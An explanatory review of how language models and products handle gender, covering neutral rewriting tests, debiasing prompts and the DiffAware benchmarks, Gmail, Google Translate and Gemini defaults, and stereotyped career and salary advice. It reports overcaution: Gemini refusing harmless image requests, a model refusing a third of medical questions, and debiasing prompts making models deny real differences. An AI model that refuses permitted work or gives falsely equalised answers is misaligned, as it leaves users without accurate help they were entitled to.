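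In French, "soldats" (soldiers) is masculine, while "armée" (army) is feminine whoever belongs to it. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) uses this property to avoid masculine plurals, replacing them with group nouns from a dictionary of 315 entries. Readers can easily accept "the readership" for "the readers", but some replacements are awkward or change the meaning. In one example, an army that regretted losing a vehicle to its own soldiers became an army that regretted losing a vehicle the army had destroyed. When Claude 3 Opus tried the same task without the dictionary, it turned a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt "to the business" of Lübeck.

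Claude's rewrites in that test had a word error rate of 12.3%, hardly better than the 12.5% for leaving the text unchanged. When the prompt included the right group nouns, the rate fell to 4.5%, close to the rule-based system's 3.8%. The first result probably understates Claude's performance slightly, because the test compares each rewrite with a single correct version. When Savoldi and colleagues gave the same sentences to three translators, all three wrote the same neutral wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

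### "Boys are careless"

Neutral wording can also preserve a stereotype and apply it to more people. The best example comes from a competition on gender-inclusive writing, where Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026) entered both tasks, as they describe in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*. In one task, they fine-tuned a model to rewrite gendered English sentences, scored 80% and came third of nine. In the other, they steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, towards inclusive text when responding to biased statements. They came sixth of seven, with about 85% for politeness and for coherence but only 65% for quality and relevance.

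They then examined 47 of the steered responses by hand and assigned each a type of failure. The most common type (25 cases, 53%) was a conflict between making the edit and staying faithful to the original. For example, "Girls are bad at science" became "People of all gender identities can excel in STEM fields." All 47 responses began with "People of all gender identities", which would soon become tiresome.

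"Boys are careless" became "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility," which extends the insult to everyone. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan count this among five cases of leftover bias, separately from the 53%. The new sentence would get a perfect score on a test that checked only whether the text treats men and women alike.

The 53% figure is less damning than it looks, because Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan partly judged the responses as minimal edits, although the competition asked for responses to biased statements. The sentence about STEM fields is a bland but reasonable reply to someone who thinks girls are bad at science, but it fails as a rewrite because it reverses the original claim. The figure also comes from one small model, without a comparison set of unsteered responses.

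### Languages with grammatical gender

"All the senators have been informed" doesn't reveal anyone's gender in English, but almost every word of the Italian equivalent, "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati", has a masculine ending. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) offers "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" ("Every member of the Senate has received the information") as a neutral alternative. This version reads well but replaces almost every word of the original.

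A quicker solution in Italian is to replace the gendered ending with a new symbol, as in "lə professorə" for a professor of any gender, an example from *GFG* (2024). Italians mostly use such forms in informal writing and online communities, and readers generally don't accept them in formal writing.

Piergentili and colleagues asked various models to rewrite 750 Italian sentences that marked gender unnecessarily. GPT-4.1 neutralised 89% of them, and its rewrites were about as close in meaning to the originals as those by professionals (93.2 against 93.3 on an automatic similarity score). Most of the smaller models did badly, often because they changed little or nothing. Models built for Italian were among the worst. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) also found that size mattered more than Italian training, and that a model trained from scratch in Italian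 mostly kept the masculine forms.

Fine-tuning small models involved a trade-off between neutralising gendered wording and preserving meaning. When Piergentili and colleagues trained them on all 163,000 available pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, the models neutralised far more but also invented unrelated content, probably in part because the neutral sentence in many pairs didn't match its partner. Training on only the half with the most similar wording kept the meaning intact, but the models then neutralised much less, and two did worse than before training, because models learn little about restructuring sentences from nearly identical pairs.

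Every sentence in this test needed neutralising, so a model that neutralised everything would get a perfect score. The test has the same weakness as a bias test where "unknown" is always the right answer.

mGeNTE, a test set built by Savoldi and colleagues, avoids this problem. For each of four languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), it has 750 English sentences that state someone's gender, with a word like "he" or "Mrs", and 750 that don't. The model has to translate the first group with the right gender and the second group neutrally, so needless neutralising and needless gendering both count as errors.

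They tested five open models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They prompted each model with an explanation of both rules, four solved examples and an instruction to label each sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it. They used GPT-4o to judge the translations, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000.

The models were good at telling sentences with a stated gender from neutral ones, and they translated the gendered sentences correctly in nearly all conditions. They were much less reliable at producing neutral translations, especially in Italian and Greek. After labelling a sentence "neutral", they often translated it with a gender anyway, in some cases more than half the time. Larger models and models with detailed guidelines in the prompt did better.

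In these languages, over-neutralisation is the rarer error, and translations usually keep a gender that the user states. The result slightly overstates how often they do, because the judge called a translation neutral only if every reference to a person was neutral. A translation that kept one gendered word and needlessly neutralised three others would still pass. The sentences also come from parliamentary debates, where clues to gender are as explicit as "Mr" and "she".

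The judge ignored names as evidence of gender. The annotation rules in *ConGA* (2026) do the same, except for well-known people whose gender is documented. Under these rules, a model that translates "Tom is a nurse" as "Tom è infermiere", with the masculine noun, has added a gender that the user didn't state. This is a sensible way to measure assumptions, since some people called Tom aren't men. It would be a poor rule for a translation app, because most users who write about Tom expect the masculine form and would be puzzled by a neutral paraphrase such as "Tom is a member of the nursing staff".

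### What readers make of it

In most tests of neutral rewriting, researchers did not ask people whether the text read naturally. Sun and colleagues and Doyen and Todirascu instead compared the output with reference sentences, and Piergentili and colleagues used automatic scores for neutrality and meaning. The closest evidence from chatbots is a study of meeting summaries by Sitaram and colleagues, whose raters scored the summaries no lower when the model had instructions about gender.

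Psychologists have studied readers more directly, though mainly to find out whom they imagine. Doyen and Todirascu describe a 2001 German experiment in which people asked to name a celebrity were more likely to name a man if the question used a masculine noun. In later studies, telling readers that a masculine noun was meant to include everyone had no effect on this bias. Research cited in *Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that plural nouns cause less of this bias than singular ones.

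These findings support avoiding the masculine in texts about people in general. But neutral wording may not be the most effective replacement. Doyen and Todirascu cite two 2023 studies in which it did less to counter the bias. They chose it anyway, partly because French speakers object to it less than to forms that add punctuation to show the feminine ending, such as "professeur·e". A developer may therefore have to choose between wording that readers accept easily and wording that does more to change whom they imagine.

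Di Natale and colleagues mention a 2014 study of German legal language in which readers rated nouns without a marked gender as more comprehensible than masculine ones, contrary to the usual complaint that gender-neutral text is harder to read. Neither paper reports effect sizes for any of these experiments, so it isn't clear how noticeable the effects would be to a reader. The results are also for role nouns in French and German, so they are weak evidence about singular "they", which can confuse readers in a way that a neutral noun can't.

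This research gives no reason to replace "he" with gender-neutral wording in a story about Tom. The bias arises when a masculine word is meant to include everyone, and "he" in that story refers only to Tom.

### Asking for inclusive forms

Models comply unevenly when a user or employer asks for a particular inclusive style. Di Natale and colleagues asked two models to translate 272 Italian sentences from legal and administrative texts into German, using forms that include people of all genders. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and only R1 reasons at length before it answers. About half of the sentences named both sexes ("il lavoratore o la lavoratrice", the male or female worker), and the rest already used an inclusive form. The table gives the percentage of translations with each outcome for the key word.

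| Outcome | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive, when the Italian named both sexes | 44.3 | 67.1 |
| Inclusive, when the Italian was already inclusive | 57.6 | 82.6 |
| Inclusive, all sentences | 50.7 | 74.6 |
| One gender only, or incoherent, all sentences | 22.4 | 10.3 |

Reasoning seems to help with gender-neutral wording because a literal translation often doesn't work. For a phrase meaning "the male or female sole auditor", V3 wrote out both forms, while R1 used a single neutral phrase. R1 also appropriately kept the separate words for maternity and paternity pay in an otherwise neutral sentence.

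These figures cover only one word or phrase per sentence. In about 15% of the translations where that word or phrase was inclusive, something else in the sentence marked a gender. Across both models, only 294 of the 544 sentences (54%) were inclusive throughout.

However, Di Natale and colleagues scored the translations strictly. They counted "Bürgerservice", an ordinary word for a citizens' help desk, as masculine because "Bürger" is the masculine word for citizen. Few German readers would take it to mean a service for men, so the figures might understate how happy a typical user would be with the translations.

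The same user might be less happy with some of the translations counted as successes. One called a mountaineer a "Bergsteiger-Person" ("mountaineer person"), which sounds as awkward in German as "fireperson" does in English. R1 copied the Italian "tutt\*" (everyone) into German as "All\*", but the German asterisk goes between the masculine and feminine endings rather than replacing one. Both models sometimes used a feminine article with an inclusive noun, as in "Die Kandidat:in".

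Automatic judges are poor at catching these mixtures. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 each agreed with the human annotator on 88% of the sentences, but they misjudged 91% and 78% of the incoherent ones, respectively. An organisation that used such a judge to check its German letters could get a good score and still send out sentences that a careful writer would reject. Schmidt's *Tackling the Generic Masculine* describes a framework for measuring whether a system prompt makes a model's German more neutral, and a company that adopts such a prompt would be wise to have a person read a sample as well.

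Translation out of gender-fair German has similar problems. Link (2025), in *Lost in translation?*, found that chatbots such as ChatGPT preserved the intent of gender-fair wording better than ordinary translation tools. But the translations mostly used neutral wording or named only men and women, and the models still had trouble including non-binary people when the prompt specifically asked for it. A neutral noun only partly meets the request of a user who wants non-binary people to be visible in the text.

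Models follow instructions about wording better in English, where the forms are simpler. Even without any intervention, the two small models that You and colleagues tested usually used the form the prompt asked for.

Some users don't want asterisks or singular "they" and prefer "he or she" or the traditional masculine. Researchers have paid much less attention to these requests. Piergentili and colleagues told models to avoid asterisks and schwas in one of their prompts, but didn't report how often the models complied. This instruction would be one of the easiest in the field to test, because a program can search the text for the symbols.

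## When the right answer depends on sex or gender

A debiasing prompt can make a model worse at questions whose right answer differs between groups, such as who is subject to the US draft. Newer models answer many of the factual ones correctly, but they also report differences that are too small to matter.

### Tests that reward treating groups alike

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness research often confuses two meanings of "discriminate": telling groups apart, and treating one of them unjustly. They think convenience is part of the reason. A tester can replace "man" with "woman" in a prompt and count any change in the answer as bias, without considering whether the answer should change.

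A review of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reports that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. That figure is slightly off because the review's table counts 40 components, with three benchmarks appearing twice. Counted by benchmark, the figure should be 30 of 37, which hardly weakens the review's argument.

They also sorted the tests into descriptive tests (the answer depends on facts or a passage), normative tests (the answer depends on a stated value) and correlation tests (the prompt leaves the right answer open). BBQ is a descriptive test and StereoSet is a correlation test. More than half of the components in the review were correlation tests. Only three components both specified what the answer depended on and required the model to recognise a difference. All three were normative, so none tested whether a model recognises a factual difference between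 groups.

### DiffAware and CtxtAware

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The four descriptive ones cover religion by country, occupations, US law and asylum claims. In the four normative ones, the model must judge which assumption about a person is more harmful, which phrase is more harmful, which groups need extra help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid borrowing from another culture.

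Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. The right answer is one of the groups in half of the questions and the third option in the rest. The occupation questions, for example, ask which of two groups was overrepresented by more than 10% relative to its share of all workers. "Neither" is right if both groups are within 5%.

The scores use these counts:

| Right answer | Model picks group 1 | Model picks group 2 | Model treats them alike |
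|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Treat them alike | D | E | F |

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware (difference awareness) is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model picks a group in questions where it should treat both alike. A perfect score on each is 1, and random guessing gives about a third.

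Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a debiasing prompt. These counts are invented:

| Prompt | A / B / C | D / E / F | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 / 50 / 250 | 100 / 100 / 800 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Debiasing | 350 / 25 / 625 | 55 / 50 / 895 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

The debiasing prompt makes the model say "neither" more often, whether or not that is right. The model gains 95 correct answers and loses 350. CtxtAware barely changes because correct and false differences shrink at about the same rate. A model can therefore have a high CtxtAware while missing most real differences.

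### What debiasing prompts did to the answers

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, looked the fairest on older benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones.

Those lower scores may reflect missing knowledge rather than reluctance to acknowledge differences. One question, for example, asks whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010, which a model could easily not know. Models that did better on MMLU's exam questions had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that post-training matters more for DiffAware. Post-training improved both scores in the five models they could compare with an earlier version.

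The experiment with debiasing prompts is better evidence because only the prompt changed. Wang and colleagues tried four such prompts on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on the normative benchmarks, but it also occurred on factual ones, where models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to answering that neither sex was. The exception was asylum, where Wang and colleagues suspect that a model prompted to be fair is more likely to grant one group's claim than to deny both.

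One of the four prompts was almost bound to fail because it told the model that considering any protected characteristic was illegal and asked it to imagine a version of the question without such characteristics. Nobody can say which sex is overrepresented under those conditions, so a wrong answer arguably follows the instructions. Another prompt was much closer to what an ordinary user might type and didn't ask the model to deny statistics: "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes."

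The mistake also appears in ordinary chat. A user asked Claude whether the army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women.

Wang and colleagues tried prompts saying, for example, that fair treatment doesn't always mean identical treatment, but these didn't solve the problem. DiffAware scores rose on the normative benchmarks but changed little on the factual ones, and CtxtAware scores generally fell because the models also found differences where there were none.

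### How far the results apply to gender

The benchmarks mix gender with race, religion and other attributes, and Wang and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. The religion and asylum questions don't compare men and women. The results therefore don't show how often a model is wrong about women or men.

The normative answers are also open to dispute. In the questions about occupations, the test counts it as correct to make an extra effort for a marginalised group that is scarce in a well-paid job. A user who opposes affirmative action would consider some of those answers wrong. Wang and colleagues also left out questions about extra help for groups that aren't marginalised, so the test has no case like a hospital that wants more male nurses. They accept that people will disagree with some of the values and advise against averaging the eight scores.

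Four of the benchmarks are explicitly about the United States, and the legal one reflects the law at the end of 2024. Its 2,000 questions are rewordings of 66 scenarios of each kind, which limits their variety. All of the questions are multiple choice, so the results are a poor guide to how a chatbot explains a difference in its own words.

The answer format can also change the scores. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested pronouns, gave newer models 250 questions from each benchmark in 22 versions. The versions differed only in how they labelled the options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its explanation. The table shows the lowest and highest scores on the two factual benchmarks that matter most for gender.

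| Model and subject | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, occupations | 0.62–0.87 | 0.50–0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, law | 0.81–0.86 | 0.64–0.73 |

Claude's DiffAware score on occupations varied by 0.25 depending on the format, so a score from a single format isn't very informative. But both models usually recognised real differences in occupations and law.

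On occupations, GPT-5.5 mostly made the opposite mistake, naming a group as overrepresented when the right answer was "neither". If half of the sampled questions called for "neither", its scores imply that it made this mistake on roughly three-quarters of that half. This may have little to do with fairness, since a model needs fairly exact figures to answer correctly when a group overrepresented by 4% doesn't count.

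### Do models use a simpler rule?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in an October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fail to use that ability. Their explanation comes from psychology, where people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead. Models may likewise be applying the easy rule "treat everyone the same" because it is hard to work out whether a group difference matters and what follows from it.

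If so, splitting the task should help. Their method has two steps:

1. The model reads the question along with two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. One gives everyone equal liberties, and the other allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The model replies "liberty" if the groups should be treated alike, or "difference" if group membership matters.
2. With that label still in the conversation, the model answers the original question.

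Zhang and colleagues compared this with four simpler approaches. They asked the question directly, had the model answer a second time (two of the three versions told it to avoid bias), gave it Rawls's principles without the separate step, or showed it two solved examples from the same benchmark. They tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative benchmarks.

The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives averages over the ten models, in percent, calculated from the published results. Overall accuracy covers both kinds of question.

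| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct question | DiffAware, two steps | Overall accuracy, direct question | Overall accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33.0 | 52.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Harmful phrases | 24.1 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 71.9 |
| Help entering occupations | 56.8 | 85.0 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Cultural borrowing | 42.9 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 64.4 |

On the last two benchmarks, the models recognised more real differences but made about as many new mistakes on questions where they should have treated groups alike. For the occupations, eight of the ten models answered "difference" in the first step at least 96% of the time, although that answer was right only half the time. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct label, average accuracy rose to about 77%. These models could act on a correct judgement about whether group membership mattered, but they mostly couldn't make that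 judgement themselves. This supports Wang and colleagues' view more than the one in the reply.

Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on the two harm benchmarks. Most of that improvement remained when Zhang and colleagues deliberately supplied the wrong label (38.9% and 69.7%), so a better first judgement can't be the main cause. Having a second turn may help, as may its instruction to "exercise your own judgment".

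The models also didn't always default to equal treatment. When asked the questions about harmful assumptions directly, four of the ten never chose the equal answer where it was correct.

Zhang and colleagues found neurons associated with each principle in seven of the models. Switching off the equal-treatment neurons lowered accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment by about 35%, and switching off the neurons for the other principle lowered DiffAware by about 17%. Switching off random neurons had a much smaller effect. The neurons therefore seem to matter for applying each principle, but this doesn't establish that models choose equal treatment because it is easier.

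In the experiment, the models answered every question with a single letter and no reasoning. A chatbot that reasons before it answers might do better, even without a special method.

Adding fairness instructions by habit can make a model's answers worse. On the questions about help entering occupations, GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware was 76.8% when asked directly. When Zhang and colleagues had it answer again with the instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, the score fell to 4.8%. This newer model was swayed at least as easily as the 2024 models, though on a question of values rather than fact.

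### Asking a factual or medical question

When asking a factual question about women or men, it is safest to leave out general instructions about bias. Someone interested in nursing could ask what percentage of nurses are women in a given country and year. A figure is easier to check than a statement that one sex is "overrepresented", and it lets the reader judge whether the difference is large. Wang and colleagues suggest having models look up facts in documents, which should help them avoid both overlooking real differences and asserting false ones. The two-step method has no proven benefit here, because Zhang and colleagues left out the factual benchmarks, reasoning that a wrong answer there could come from missing knowledge.

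Neither team tested medical questions. The closest evidence comes from *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small open models on explanations of when group differences matter. It then tested Llama-3-8B on 280 open-ended questions, 70 of them about medical advice. Before training, the model handled group differences appropriately in 42% of its medical answers and refused to answer 33% of the questions. After training, these figures were 79% and 3%.

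This shows that refusals are avoidable, but it is weaker evidence about current chatbots, which are far more capable than Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the results don't separate questions about sex from those about ancestry or other attributes. About a fifth of the medical answers were still inappropriate after training.

The training also made the model's explanations more harmful in 435 of 1,624 test cases, for instance by presenting a prejudice as normal, even as its decisions improved on Wang and colleagues' benchmarks. Pan and colleagues reduced the number to 119 by training on safer explanations. They took the prompts for this further training from the test set, so the reduction might be smaller on new questions.

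A patient should ask directly whether the answer differs by sex, and by how much. Hiding the patient's gender balanced one model's triage ratings, but it would be a mistake if a dose or a diagnosis depends on it. Pronouns may not give the model enough information. For example, a transgender man who uses "he" may be able to become pregnant, so a question about a drug's safety should mention that possibility. A good answer would take it into account and still call him "he".

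## Default behaviour set by developers and the costs to users

Most people use a product whose developer has already decided how it handles gender. When that decision doesn't suit them, they have to correct a pronoun or rewrite a paragraph, or they unknowingly act on worse advice.

No single default works for every request, and some well-known failures happened because a product applied a reasonable default to requests it didn't suit. Researchers have some evidence of what users lose when replies are stereotyped, but very little on how much time or trust they lose when replies use neutral wording they didn't want.

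### Six ways to handle gender

Suppose a manager asks a language model to write a reference letter for a nurse named Sam. The table compares six ways a product could handle Sam's gender.

| What the product does | Time | Control | Accuracy | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a stated gender | A word or two from the user | Full | High, if the text keeps to it | Up to the user |
| Asks | One extra exchange | Full | High | Up to the user |
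| Offers both versions | Two texts to read | A choice of two | One version is usually right | Women and men equally, but nobody else |
| Varies at random | None, unless the guess is wrong | Little on the first try | Fine for invented people, poor for real ones | Balanced over many requests |
| Stays neutral | Some editing if the user wanted a gender | Little on the first try | Rarely wrong, but sometimes vague | Nobody is visibly a woman or a man |
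| Declines | The user does the work | Full, but without help | No errors and no answer | None |

Obeying applies only when the user has stated a gender, and the other five are ways of filling the gap when the user hasn't.

Asking looks like the safest way to fill the gap, but it wastes time if the user doesn't care. A rough rule is to ask when

p × F > A

where *p* is the chance that a guess would be wrong in a way that matters to the user, *F* is the time it takes to fix and *A* is the time it takes to answer the question. Suppose a fix takes 40 seconds and an answer takes 5. If one user in 20 minds which gender the nurse in a bedtime story has, guessing costs 2 seconds on average, so the product should guess. If a guess about Sam is wrong half the time, it costs 20 seconds, so the product should ask. (These numbers are invented.) The rule understates the case for asking about Sam, because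 the manager might not notice the wrong pronoun before sending the letter.

Neutral wording would also work for Sam's letter, and many managers would readily accept it. It does more harm in fiction, where female characters can nearly disappear, as *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reported of children's stories.

### Gmail leaves out the pronoun

Smart Compose, which Google launched in Gmail in May 2018, suggests the rest of a sentence while the user types. In January 2018, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the feature suggested "Do you want to meet him?" A team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, which carried Reuters interviews. None worked well enough, so the team stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. Global News calls this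 a new policy in November 2018, but Google told Mashable for *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist* that it was already in place at launch.

This is a mild way of declining, because the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something, and a user who wanted "him" had to type three letters. The user also kept full control over the wording of the email.

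The ban was still broader than it needed to be. As Google described it, Smart Compose wouldn't suggest "him" even after the user had written "Tom says he is free on Monday", which already gives Tom's pronoun. But the feature had little room for a more complex approach. *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) lists speed among the main challenges, because suggestions have to keep up with the user's typing. Asking about the investor's gender wouldn't have saved time either, since the user could type "him" faster than they could read the question.

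Google applied the same policy to Smart Reply, its feature for short ready-made answers, and LinkedIn avoided gendered pronouns in its own version. This restriction would inconvenience users more in a chatbot, because a chatbot writes whole texts. If it never wrote "he" or "she", a novelist would have to add hundreds of pronouns by hand.

In 2018, software from Agolo, a company that summarises business documents, couldn't always match pronouns to names, so it included several sentences from the original to give the reader more context. This made the summaries longer, which the company's chief technology officer considered better than missing details. That seems right for business documents, where a mistake about who did what could be expensive.

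### Google Translate shows two answers

Turkish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", but translation software can't leave the English pronoun blank for the user to fill in. Google Translate previously used "he" when translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" and "she" for the same sentence about a nurse. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, explains that the product gave only one translation even when both genders were possible, so it repeated existing biases.

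In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both masculine and feminine translations of some gender-neutral text. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* describes the change, which covered phrases and sentences from Turkish to English, and single words from English to French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The Turkish system had to recognise that a sentence was gender-neutral, produce a masculine and a feminine translation, and check that they differed only in gender. They often differed in other ways too, so the system failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible sentences. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a simpler replacement that translates the sentence once, checks whether the translation has added a gender, and if so rewrites it in the other gender.

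For a short sentence, this is probably the best of the six options. The user reads a few extra words, sees that the original didn't specify a gender, and picks the right version. Someone who doesn't know Turkish couldn't have learned from a single translation that the gender was unspecified.

Offering a masculine and a feminine version doesn't scale to longer texts. A text about *n* people whose gender is unspecified has 2ⁿ versions, so a text about a doctor, a nurse and a patient has eight. A product could instead let the user set each person's gender separately, which amounts to asking the user. Two versions also leave out non-binary people, and they are unnecessary when the user has already written "she".

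### Gemini varied people who should have stayed the same

Gemini's image tool is a clear example of a good default applied to requests it did not suit. Google launched the tool in February 2024 and stopped it from generating images of people about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because users who ask for football players or a person walking a dog may well want one. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting.

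The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan says that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't explain how the tuning worked or how many requests went wrong. The public criticism was mostly about race, but the same mistake can happen with gender, because an instruction to show a range of people doesn't specify whose gender the user left open.

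Gemini's refusals were a much bigger problem for users than Smart Compose's lack of gendered pronoun suggestions. Gmail users can type "him" themselves, but few people can paint a picture that Gemini won't make. Google then paused Gemini's generation of images of people for everyone, including users whose requests had worked.

Raghavan had also overseen Gmail's engineering when it stopped suggesting gendered pronouns. In 2018 he told Reuters that "the only reliable technique we have is to be conservative". That approach was sensible for a feature that completes people's sentences, but it worked poorly for an image generator because users ask for specific pictures.

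### Written rules for chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The text is in the public domain, and OpenAI has released some of the prompts it uses to test models against it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* warns that the company does not announce every change to the Spec, so users have to look up the current rules.

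The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by who gave them. Some of OpenAI's own rules come first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's. Below these are defaults, which a user can change by asking or sometimes just through context. Gender-neutral wording is almost certainly only a default, so if a user calls Tom "he", the model should too. The rules also forbid hateful content about protected groups, including degrading stereotypes, but they let the model discuss stereotypes and work on text that the user supplies. They appear to allow a portrayal of a contented housewife, since it isn't hateful.

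Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It distinguishes three parties whose wishes Claude has to consider: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Its examples of excessive caution include refusing to engage with fiction and lecturing people who didn't ask for it. It also lists equal and fair treatment among the things Claude should weigh.

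Both documents therefore favour following the user's choice when a prompt specifies a character's gender, and neither forbids stereotyped characters in themselves. They give less guidance when the prompt leaves gender open, since a single story about a nurse breaks none of these rules whether the nurse is a woman or a man.

Operators, the companies that build apps on a model, can add debiasing instructions in a prompt that users don't see. If an app changes a character named Tom from "he" to "they", the writer may blame the model when the operator's prompt is the cause. The writer could try the same request in another product, but has no direct way to find out.

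### US government rules

A US executive order from July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its examples are all of overcorrection, including an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

The truth-seeking principle supports direct answers to factual questions, such as what share of nurses are women. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, because people disagree about whether an even split of male and female engineers in stories is neutral or ideological. But the order exempts judgements that the user asks for, so a government chatbot could presumably still write about a 1950s housewife if a federal employee asked it to.

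In follow-up guidance in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to give users a way to report outputs that break them. These rules apply only to government purchases, but they may still affect the chatbots that the public uses, since a company would probably rather train one model than two.

### Advice that depends on who is asking

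In October 2026, the children's rights organisation Plan International reported that ChatGPT 5.3 gave girls and boys different advice. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), an article in a Finnish magazine, describes the findings:

- Girls who asked about work got suggestions such as nursing and childcare, while boys got suggestions such as doctor and firefighter.
- ChatGPT encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than girls.
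- On weight control, it more often recommended light exercise such as walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys.
- It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys.

The testers used private browsing, so earlier conversations couldn't have influenced the answers. Bustos (2026), in *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos*, also reports the difference in job and pay advice. Neither article reports how many times the testers asked each question, so readers can't tell whether girls would get the stereotyped answer usually or only occasionally. The report also drew on a survey of about 100 young people, but the survey covered how they use AI, so it can't show how common the stereotyped advice is.

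The four findings aren't equally bad. A girl who mentions her gender when asking for career advice hasn't asked for a feminine career, and advice on pay shouldn't depend on gender. In both cases, debiasing would make the model follow the request more closely. Warnings about eating disorders are different because these disorders are more common among girls. Removing the warnings would treat boys and girls equally but wouldn't help either group. It would be better to warn boys too when their questions suggest a problem.

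Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) reports a study in which AI models set lower salary targets for women. *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (Broderick, 2026) seems to cover the same research. *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (LLYC, 2026) found that 56% of responses described young women as fragile, but the figure deserves some caution because LLYC, a consultancy, released the study for International Women's Day as both research and publicity.

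Lower salary targets are the easiest of these costs to measure in money. Suppose a model tells a man to ask for $60,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $58,000, and the employer agrees to both. She loses $2,000 in the first year, and more later if her raises are percentages of her salary. Most employers don't simply agree to the first request, and some people ignore the advice, so the average loss would be smaller, but still much larger than the inconvenience of changing "their" to "his".

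### Plainer replies to women's wording

A user can also get a different reply without mentioning gender. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version had features that linguists associate with women's writing: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" and "my". They gave both versions to GPT-4 and three open models, all of them now old.

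The wording associated with women generally led to replies with shorter words and a lower reading level, especially for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also less formal in all three kinds of document. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies as shorter, but word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, one of the 12 combinations of model and document.

The user's apparent gender doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers told the model to sign the document with a typical woman's or man's name, the name had almost no effect. They suggest that models may treat the wording as a proxy for gender, but their evidence for this is thin. They could detect both the wording and the gender of the name most easily in the same layer of a small Llama model, but they report that the two were largely separate there. A man who writes "maybe we could" would presumably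 get the plainer email too, but women would still get it more often, which puts them at a disadvantage if the email is worse.

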